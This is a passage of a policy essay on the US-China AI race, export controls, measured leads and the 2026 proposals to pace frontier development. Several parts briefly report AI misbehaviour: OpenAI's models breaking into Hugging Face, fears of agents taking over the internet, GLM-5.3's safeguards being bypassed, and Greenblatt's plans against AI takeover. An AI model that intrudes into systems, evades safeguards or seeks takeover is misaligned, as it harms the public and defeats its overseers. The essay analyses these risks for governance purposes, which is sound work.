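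DeepSeek tests the weights without the guardrails of its online service, which is the right test for a model that people will download. But a model's tier depends on how it compares with competitors' models. Suppose a DeepSeek model is in L3 because it matches the best closed American model at hacking. Without becoming any less dangerous, it would drop to L2 if an American company released a stronger closed model, and to L1 if someone released stronger open weights. In L1, it would no longer need the committee's approval.

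The reasoning is similar to that of OpenAI's clause about careless rivals, though the red lines limit how far DeepSeek can relax its standards in the upper tiers. Still, under these rules, a given Chinese model gets less scrutiny if the American frontier advances faster. This effect has not yet been observed, because DeepSeek has only just published the policy. Liu also doubts that companies will keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with profit.

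There is no good evidence yet on whether the speed of American developers has caused any Chinese company to shorten its tests or cut its safety staff. Comparing how long Chinese companies test their models with the dates of rivals' launches would help, as it would for OpenAI.

Anthropic argues that a large lead would give the United States more influence over Chinese safety practice, but it offers no test of this. The Chinese companies took their safety steps in the autumn of 2026, when the gap averaged only about four months. That much progress evidently did not require a large American lead, though one might have produced more.

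## Anthropic's proposal to widen the lead and spend part of it on safety

Safety work that takes months conflicts with racing unless a developer is far enough ahead to slow down and still lead. The possibility of such a lead is the main reply to the self-undermining argument, and Amodei gave a simple version of it in his early-2025 interview with ChinaTalk. He suggested that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could spend six months of that lead making sure its own systems were safe and still be ahead.

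Amodei did not deny that races are dangerous. He expected two evenly matched countries to keep racing whatever the risk, because AI has so much economic and military value. He also thought opponents of AI legislation were "absolutely correct" that if the United States slowed down, China would overtake it. So he wanted to widen the American lead first and then use part of it for safety. This was his best guess, though he admitted it might be futile.

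### Holding the rival back instead of speeding up

A country can widen its lead by accelerating or by holding its rival back. Amodei pointed out that the more a country accelerates, the less time it has to be careful.

An example with invented dates shows the difference. Suppose the United States would build some dangerous kind of AI in 2030 and China in 2031. If American developers speed up and build it in 2029, they double their lead to two years but lose a year of preparation. If they then use six months of the lead for safety work, they recover only half of that year. If export controls instead delay China until 2032, the lead is also two years, but American developers still have until 2030 to prepare and can use six months of the lead to prepare further.

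Export controls are thus only a partial answer to the third step of the self-undermining argument, that staying ahead requires speed, because Amodei still expected the United States to need some acceleration.

He also said the controls were never likely to stop a company from getting about 50,000 advanced chips, the number DeepSeek reportedly had. But a million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, and a purchase that large is much harder to hide. He thought Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years. That would be too late to matter if the critical period came between 2026 and 2030, as he expected.

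Export controls do nothing about the race among American companies, so the plan also needs domestic rules. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Western companies, unlike countries, can all be brought under the same law.

### How Anthropic would get a lead of one to two years

Anthropic developed the argument in its May 2026 paper on competition with China. It estimated that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they closed two routes by which Chinese developers keep up:

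- **American chips.** Smugglers bring chips into China, and Chinese companies rent them in other countries. US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres, which is possible because US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill when the paper came out.
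- **American models.** Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect the answers of American models and train their own models on them. This is called distillation. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that it is illegal, and wants American companies to share information about it.

In the paper's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese models are only a few months behind. That is roughly where they already were, so the proposal would require a large change, not just preserving the existing lead.

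According to the paper, a long lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI. Unlike the interview, though, the paper does not set aside six months, or any other share of the lead, for safety work. It also recommends that the government speed up the adoption of AI at home and the export of American AI, and a government could follow all of its recommendations without ever slowing down.

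Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls, because they would handicap its competitors. But it has also given up some sales. Its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) that in September 2025 the company had stopped selling to businesses anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. He called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up, and urged the administration not to allow sales of chips like Nvidia's H200. Six days later, Trump announced that he would allow them.

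### The lead in late 2026

The United States does not have a two-year lead to spend on safety. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) pairs each major open-weight model with the first public closed model to reach the same score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

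That figure grows each day until a better Chinese model appears. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and would have been about 53 if Raschka had used the model's launch date, 24 October. Epoch AI's four-month average for early 2026 is less sensitive to the choice of day.

Other tests give longer leads. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the hacking abilities of closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, had put the hacking gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry and AISI used different tests, so the October figure doesn't mean that the gap had widened again. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of the group's collected results, gives a gap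 of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Public benchmarks may also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. One possible reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

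People who follow the competition closely tend to give figures in the middle of this range. In an October 2026 talk, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Biden, put the lead at about six months and said the United States should not sacrifice safety to stay ahead (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). In November, the writer Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

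All the benchmark figures compare released models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This could make the true lead longer or shorter, because Chinese companies also keep some of their best models closed.

If the United States spent a quarter of its lead on safety, as Amodei's example implies, a 93-day lead would allow about three weeks of safety work. METR had that long to test o3 and thought it was short. A lead of six to seven months would allow six or seven weeks. Only a 24-month lead, the top of Anthropic's range, would allow the six months that OpenAI reportedly spent testing GPT-4.

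### A large gap in chips and a small gap in models

The American advantage in computing power is much larger than these leads suggest. Wang puts it at about seven to one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which is a similar ratio.

The gap in manufacturing is even wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia's chips will supply about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei's. Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, because export controls restrict what it most needs in order to expand.

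Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated how many chips they held. Their central estimate is the equivalent of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

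These figures support Anthropic's claim that the controls restrict China's supply of chips. They also show that an enormous advantage in chips has so far produced a lead of only a few months. Chinese developers can rent American chips abroad, and they don't have to rediscover what American companies have found.

### How a follower profits from the leader's speed

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that racing ahead often speeds up the competitor too. They describe several ways in which knowledge reaches a follower:

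1. **Publication.** Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI used it to overtake Google.
2. **Open release.** DeepSeek built some of its smaller models on Meta's Llama.
3. **Distillation.** Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax.
4. **Proof that something works.** OpenAI revealed little about how it made o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own four months later.
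5. **Theft.** AI models sit in the networked data centres of private companies, which are easier to break into than classified government facilities.

Racing makes AI models easier to steal. The Institute for Progress argues that an American developer risks falling behind its American competitors if it pays for enough security to keep out China's best state-backed hackers. A company can therefore gain a few weeks on them by neglecting security, but lose the whole country's lead if someone steals its model.

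A simple model shows what copying does to a lead. Suppose the leader advances at speed *v*. The follower advances at speed *w* through its own research, and also by copying, which goes faster when there is more to copy. If the speed of copying is *k* times the gap, the gap stops changing once the follower is moving as fast as the leader. Measured in months, the lead is then

(1 − *w*/*v*) / *k*.

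If copying supplies about 80% of the follower's progress, as in Gan's two-country model, *w*/*v* is 0.2. With a four-month lead, *k* is then 0.2 a month, and the formula gives these results:

| Change | Lead once the gap settles |
|---|---|
| None | 4 months |
| Leader doubles its speed | 4.5 months |
| Follower's own research slows by half | 4.5 months |
| Follower copies half as fast | 8 months |
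| Follower's research and copying both slow by half | 9 months |

Doubling the leader's speed adds only two weeks to the lead. It more than doubles the gap in capability, which would help someone seeking military superiority. But safety researchers need months, and they would have half as long to study each generation of models. Slowing the follower's own research adds the same two weeks without reducing that study time, as Amodei's distinction implies. Limiting copying lengthens the lead much more.

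Accelerating widens the lead more when the follower relies mostly on its own research than when it mostly copies the leader. If copying supplied only 40% of the follower's progress, for example, doubling the leader's speed would lengthen a four-month lead to seven months.

There is some evidence that Chinese developers make advances of their own. She Zongming points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation, and Moonshot attributes the strength of its K3 models to its own changes in architecture. Some technologies, though, are hard to copy. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades because the knowledge lies in factories and skilled staff. This is a reason to expect export controls on chipmaking equipment to stay effective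 for longer than secrecy about models.

A better test began in November 2026, when American officials and AI companies acted against chip smuggling, the rental of chips abroad and distillation at the same time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the lead to grow from between three and six months to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives nine months as the upper limit. If they are right, blocking all three routes would still leave the United States with a lead shorter than the 12 months in Anthropic's proposal.

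### Whether export controls make the race worse

China may see the controls as an attack. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls the first controls, from October 2022, sweeping, unilateral and extraterritorial, and describes them as an attempt to undermine China's chip industry. Arbel and Tokson warn of a security dilemma, in which one state acts to protect itself, another sees a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. They are writing about faster investment in AI, but the same reasoning applies to measures meant to slow a rival. A shortage of chips also pushes Chinese developers to use the ones they have more efficiently.

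Anthropic replies that China was trying to become self-sufficient long before the controls, through its Made in China 2025 programme and a large chip fund, and that it still can't make enough advanced chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It adds that finding more efficient methods also takes computing power, because researchers have to run many experiments.

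RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the controls can't easily stop a single training run but do raise costs for the whole industry, so China's competitive models don't prove that the controls have failed. RAND also blames American officials for acting months late on chips they had been warned about.

These replies address China's chip industry better than they address China's fears. Beijing was ambitious before 2022, but the controls may still have made it more hostile. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety depends on the ratio of lead to enmity, so controls that doubled the lead and raised enmity by half would still make the leader safer. Nobody has measured how the controls affected enmity. A very long lead, however the United States obtained it, might also provoke the attack that Katzke and Futerman fear.

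### Leads that people did and did not spend

Even a secure lead improves safety only if its holder slows down or uses the time in some other way. The clearest recent example of a company doing so is Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Selected organisations used the model to defend important software and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). By September, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had similar hacking abilities, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's tests.

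Defenders therefore had about five months' head start, which helped but was not long enough for them to finish their work. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at about $1,000 for each of six versions. Anthropic used its lead by restricting a release. It gave up some sales but did not have to stop developing stronger models.

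Stopping development is much harder, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to do that alone. Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, it would have paused training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic gave three main reasons:

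- If one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.
- Governments had not followed with rules of their own, because the political mood had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- A single company could not meet some of the strictest requirements, such as protecting models from the most capable state hackers, without outside help.

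Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense while competitors were moving ahead so fast. This is an example of racing undermining its own justification, since Anthropic joined the race to make it safer and then gave up a safety commitment because of the race.

But the policy still provides for Anthropic to delay development if its leaders judge both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This is close to Amodei's 2025 proposal to spend part of a lead on safety, applied to one company instead of a country. Its weakness is that the executives who decide whether both conditions hold would lose money by pausing. In a close race, they can also honestly doubt that they are ahead. Anthropic did delay training a model in November 2026, so the February change does not mean that it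 will never slow down.

The atomic bomb is a less encouraging precedent. Many of the scientists who built it joined because they feared Germany would build one first. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos captured the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg and found that Germany was nowhere near making a bomb. The United States was years ahead of the rival that had justified the project, but it kept going at full speed. It tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and used two against Japan in August.

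Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled why others stayed. Some wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, the project's director, say months before he left that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

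The comparison is limited because the United States was still at war with Japan, and nobody had planned to use a lead over Germany for safety work. But the project shows how easily a new reason for speed can replace the old one. If China fell two years behind, an American AI company would still have American competitors, investors waiting for returns and researchers curious about the next model.

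### What a few months could pay for

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked out how plans for avoiding an AI takeover should change with the time available. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts the possibilities by who is willing to act:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | Around ten years |
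| B | The US government, which makes lead time for American companies a top priority | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, which will spend much of its own lead | A lead of two to nine months |
| D | Ten to thirty people inside a leading company that is mostly unwilling | Hardly any, with about 3% of computing power |

Anthropic's 12 to 24 months would make Plan B possible. With a decade or even a few years, researchers could study models at one level of capability before anyone built the next, and engineers could improve security enough to keep out state hackers. With only a few months, a company has to choose carefully when to slow down, and probably has to rely on its own AI systems for much of the safety research. Just discovering a problem can take longer than that. Anthropic didn't discover a January 2026 break-in until August.

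In Greenblatt's Plan C, the two-to-nine-month lead is over every developer that is less willing to spend time on safety, including American ones. The leads measured in late 2026 look long enough, but they are leads over Chinese developers. Several American companies release flagship models within weeks of one another, so the leading one may have much less than two months unless its competitors slow down too.

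Greenblatt thinks the risk of a takeover is far higher under Plan D than under Plan C, even though the leading company could be equally far ahead in both. The difference is that under Plan C the company is willing to use its lead for safety, and export controls can't make a company willing to do that.

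## The slowdown proposals of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down, and Anthropic then delayed training its next model. This was the first large test of whether a leading company would give up part of its lead for safety before a public failure forced it to.

Many of the industry's employees had already asked for something similar. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was published in late July, soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies have signed it. They warned that once AI automates AI research, capabilities might grow faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, though they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their reason was that every company and country was under "intense competitive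 pressure" not to slow down alone. This is the third step of the self-undermining argument, made here by employees of the companies that are racing.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei had seen little point in earlier calls for a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, he explains that researchers in 2023 would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. Models were too weak to deceive people significantly or carry out cyberattacks, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

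Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. It did little damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

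He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, because the law restricts what competitors may agree on.
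3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argues that democracies acting by themselves can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. A longer slowdown could let those projects pull ahead. He expects Chinese developers to take alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". If those developers avoid a disaster, he expects them to be able to dominate democracies militarily. The first fear is about the safety differential, and the second is enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' sense.

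The phrase "carefully preventing" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, where Amodei writes that less severe incidents like the one at OpenAI had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American developers may be safer than Chinese ones, but they had not prevented those risks.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what a Chinese lead would consist of. One country might have the best model while the other had more AI in its factories and a stronger robotics industry, and a small advantage on benchmarks isn't enough to win a war. This weakens the military half of Amodei's case, at least for leads of a few months.

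Amodei writes in the essay that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. But most measurements in late 2026 put the American lead at three to seven months. A slowdown of a year or two would last longer than that lead, so his own condition rules it out unless China slows down too.

### Five principles and a six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes a federal law based on five principles:

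1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company waits before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it.
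5. **Pacing.** If a model reaches certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, the law blocks its training or deployment.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk, including models that a company uses only internally. This would give an American agency power over AI comparable to the FDA's power over vaccines. An agency with that power could have intervened before the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model, but it would still lack an agreed test for unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power but expects contested judgement calls, given the state of risk-assessment science.

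The law would not replace stricter state rules in most areas or protect companies from liability, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Anthropic did not wait for Congress. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports what it did by itself:

- It put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.) It plans to use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.
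- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.
- It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

No incident caused the delay. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei told readers he wanted to hold the company to a higher standard. Anthropic did have reason for concern, because a few weeks earlier it had said that its models met its own threshold for dramatically speeding up AI research.

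### What OpenAI and xAI did

Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei's first essay by the evening of 12 September. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had argued the opposite two days earlier.

They gave up nothing by agreeing. OpenAI did lose time that autumn, but largely through setbacks. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, which together delayed the company by weeks to months. OpenAI may therefore have lost as much time as Anthropic gave up by choice, but it still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

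Musk signed the White House accord, but xAI does not seem to have announced any delay. Google DeepMind emphasized speed. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's second essay, the company credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

### How much later dangerous AI would arrive

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

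The project has a model of how AI systems speed up AI research. Its forecasters estimate a policy's effect by comparing when AI reaches various milestones with and without the policy. The inputs are very uncertain, so they do this for a wide range of assumptions and report the median.

The delay is so short because Anthropic is postponing only one training run. Its researchers can meanwhile improve their training methods and existing models, and the postponed run will benefit from what they learn. If Anthropic had stopped all research for six weeks, it would have lost about six weeks of progress. Lifland estimates that postponing the run sets it back by 5% to 7% of that.

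Waiting periods have a larger effect if companies keep to them throughout the takeoff. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), by two of the project's forecasters, estimates the effect of capping the share of computing power that companies may spend on capability research.

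| Measure | Modelled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
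| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

It may seem odd that a 14-day wait can cause a 37-day delay. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to the capability of the best model that researchers may use, and they have to wait *L* days before using each new one. For short waits, the total delay is then about

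*L* × ln(*G*),

where *G* is how many times capability multiplies over the takeoff. If it multiplies tenfold, ln(*G*) is about 2.3, so a 14-day wait causes a delay of about 32 days and a 60-day wait about 138 days. These are close to Gould and Bostock's results from the much more detailed model. Each wait slows the research that leads to the next model, so the losses accumulate.

None of the waiting periods is nearly as long as the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The 15% cap might provide one extra year, but Larsen and Dean think even that would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

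Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. The estimate also leaves out several things that matter for safety:

- **What Anthropic does with the time.** A company has to secure a model's weights before they exist, so for that purpose it gains the full six weeks. If researchers are trying to work out how to align superintelligence, what counts is how long they have before it arrives, and they gain two or three days.
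- **The other measures.** The estimate covers only the training delay. Moving more than 100 people out of capability work might slow Anthropic down more than the delay does, and they will also be doing safety work.
- **How rivals respond.** In Gan's model of three companies, the size of the prize determines whether rivals slow down or speed up when one company slows.

The delay could be closer to six weeks if AI progress relies more on large new training runs than the forecasters assume.

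A company can also do more safety work without delaying its research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that moves computing power from serving customers to safety work. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, this lowers it to 51% without changing when any capability arrives. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. Much of the burden of Anthropic's pause in releases similarly falls on its customers. However, Gan's model fixes the limits on lost services and delay in advance, and a company that serves its customers worse may lose them to a competitor.

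### Whether slowing down helps China

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. "Gift" greatly exaggerates what Anthropic has done so far, since its delay of two or three days is 2% to 3% of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured in early December. The objection is stronger against the law that Amodei proposes, because delaying every American company by two to five months could use up most of the lead if China kept going at the same speed.

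Parrack argues that the United States can do this because its real advantage is computing power, and it has about nine times as much as China. The largest American developers each have about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make their research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. These figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. An American company could therefore match its Chinese counterpart's speed with about 29% of its computing power and use the rest for safety work and customers.

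Parrack says this could fail if China pooled its computing power in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls stopped working. Another concern is that the American advantage in chips has so far produced a lead of only a few months. But Parrack argues that slowing down could also protect this lead by giving American companies time to guard against theft.

Chinese experts in the state-run Global Times saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and they are right about one of Amodei's aims. He writes that the United States need not lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown, and he wants talks with China to go together with export controls. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also asked Congress to pass three bills meant to hold China back. Shultz (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador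 to China* that Amodei told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States was offering to slow down only as much as it could while staying ahead.

The concern about safety may still be sincere. By delaying, Anthropic loses ground to OpenAI and Google and does nothing to slow China. Ma Jihua, one of those experts, expected each company to wait for the others to slow down, but Anthropic slowed first, though not by much.

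### Anthropic's critics

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement mainly accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause unilaterally. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

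The facts largely support the charge. By Anthropic's own account, its AI was dramatically speeding up its research. The company went public the day after the statement, raising $81 billion. In September, Karpf (2026) had pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and had argued that the industry should not regulate itself.

In the second essay, Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and others copy them to attract staff and customers. He thinks this works better if Anthropic is in the lead, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". As evidence that rivals copy Anthropic, he says they adopt a safety practice after job candidates tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure how much safety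 the strategy has added or how much it has sped up the AI race. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to join both races, and that the safety standards at Anthropic's "top" are still woefully inadequate.

The 14-day wait, which Amodei announced 12 days after the statement, partly answers the charge because it limits how quickly Anthropic can use AI to improve AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. The comparison is fair if the danger is close. If it is still years away, practising with a short wait is more useful, and even Lifland, who wants a pause as soon as possible, values the wait as practice.

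The statement is about absolute safety, so it doesn't contradict the view that Anthropic is safer than its rivals.

### Whether the United States could slow down alone

The essay *America First*, written after the July letter, points out that many people hold two conflicting beliefs, that China will overtake the United States if American companies slow down and that Chinese companies progress mainly by copying American models. If the second is right, Chinese companies would have less to copy after an American slowdown and would slow down too, without a treaty. The AI Futures Project makes the same point and adds that there would be less worth stealing. *America First* acknowledges that this is speculation and calls for measurements of how much of each foreign model derives from American ones.

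The simple copying model used earlier to estimate what racing does to a lead also shows how much depends on that measurement. Suppose the lead is four months and American companies halve their speed:

| Share of Chinese progress that comes from copying | Result |
|---|---|
| 80% | The American lead settles at 3 months |
| 40% | China draws level after about 16 months and then pulls ahead |

In this model, the United States can slow down alone to the speed Chinese companies would go without copying. If it slows further, it eventually loses the lead.

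The essay's claim that only one country can produce a frontier model looks weaker than it did in the summer. Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored GPT-6 Astra in October, though by December it was well behind the best American models again. *America First* itself credits Chinese developers with techniques that American companies now use. The United States could probably slow down somewhat on its own without losing its lead, but nobody knows by how much.

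Amodei's 14-day wait fits this reasoning fairly well, because it doesn't reduce the American advantage in chips. Pausing public releases might also help, since Chinese companies can't distil a model they can't use. But *America First* notes that companies could release models more slowly without slowing their internal research much. That would protect the lead without giving safety researchers more time before dangerous AI exists.

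### What makes a joint slowdown difficult

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

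Several executives have publicly agreed with an essay, which is far less than signing a contract, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage anything more specific. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose other ways to structure safety talks. Their suspicion has some basis, since an agreement to slow down could also protect the leading companies from competition. A law would avoid most of this problem because companies could comply without making an agreement with one another. Anthropic's delay doesn't raise the problem either, because a company may slow down by itself.

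Verification is a harder problem. Even a simple waiting period is easy to evade, because a company could keep its new model off the computers that inspectors watch and use it for research on other computers. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every form of pacing requires companies to report what they use their computing power for, and outside auditors to check the reports. Embedded evaluators could help with verification inside American companies. A deal with China would need comparable checks on Chinese data centres, and the employees who signed the July letter warned that the tools for pacing the whole frontier did not yet exist.

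Leicht (2026) points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that supporters also haven't settled what "pacing" should mean in practice. A waiting period, a cap on computing power and a ban on models that fail a safety test would all count, but they would slow different companies by different amounts. As long as the proposal is vague, Altman and Musk can endorse it without accepting any particular limit.

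Trump hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, for a state visit later in September. According to Amodei's second essay, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, or let either check what the other is building, so it does little to make a joint slowdown possible.

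### How much restraint Anthropic could afford

Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence than OpenAI's August delay that a racing company can slow down. No failure of its own forced the decision, which came only 11 days after its stock-market debut, when disappointing investors would have been especially damaging. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh. A single day's trading proves little, but the rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do serious harm. It may also mean they thought the delay was too small to matter.

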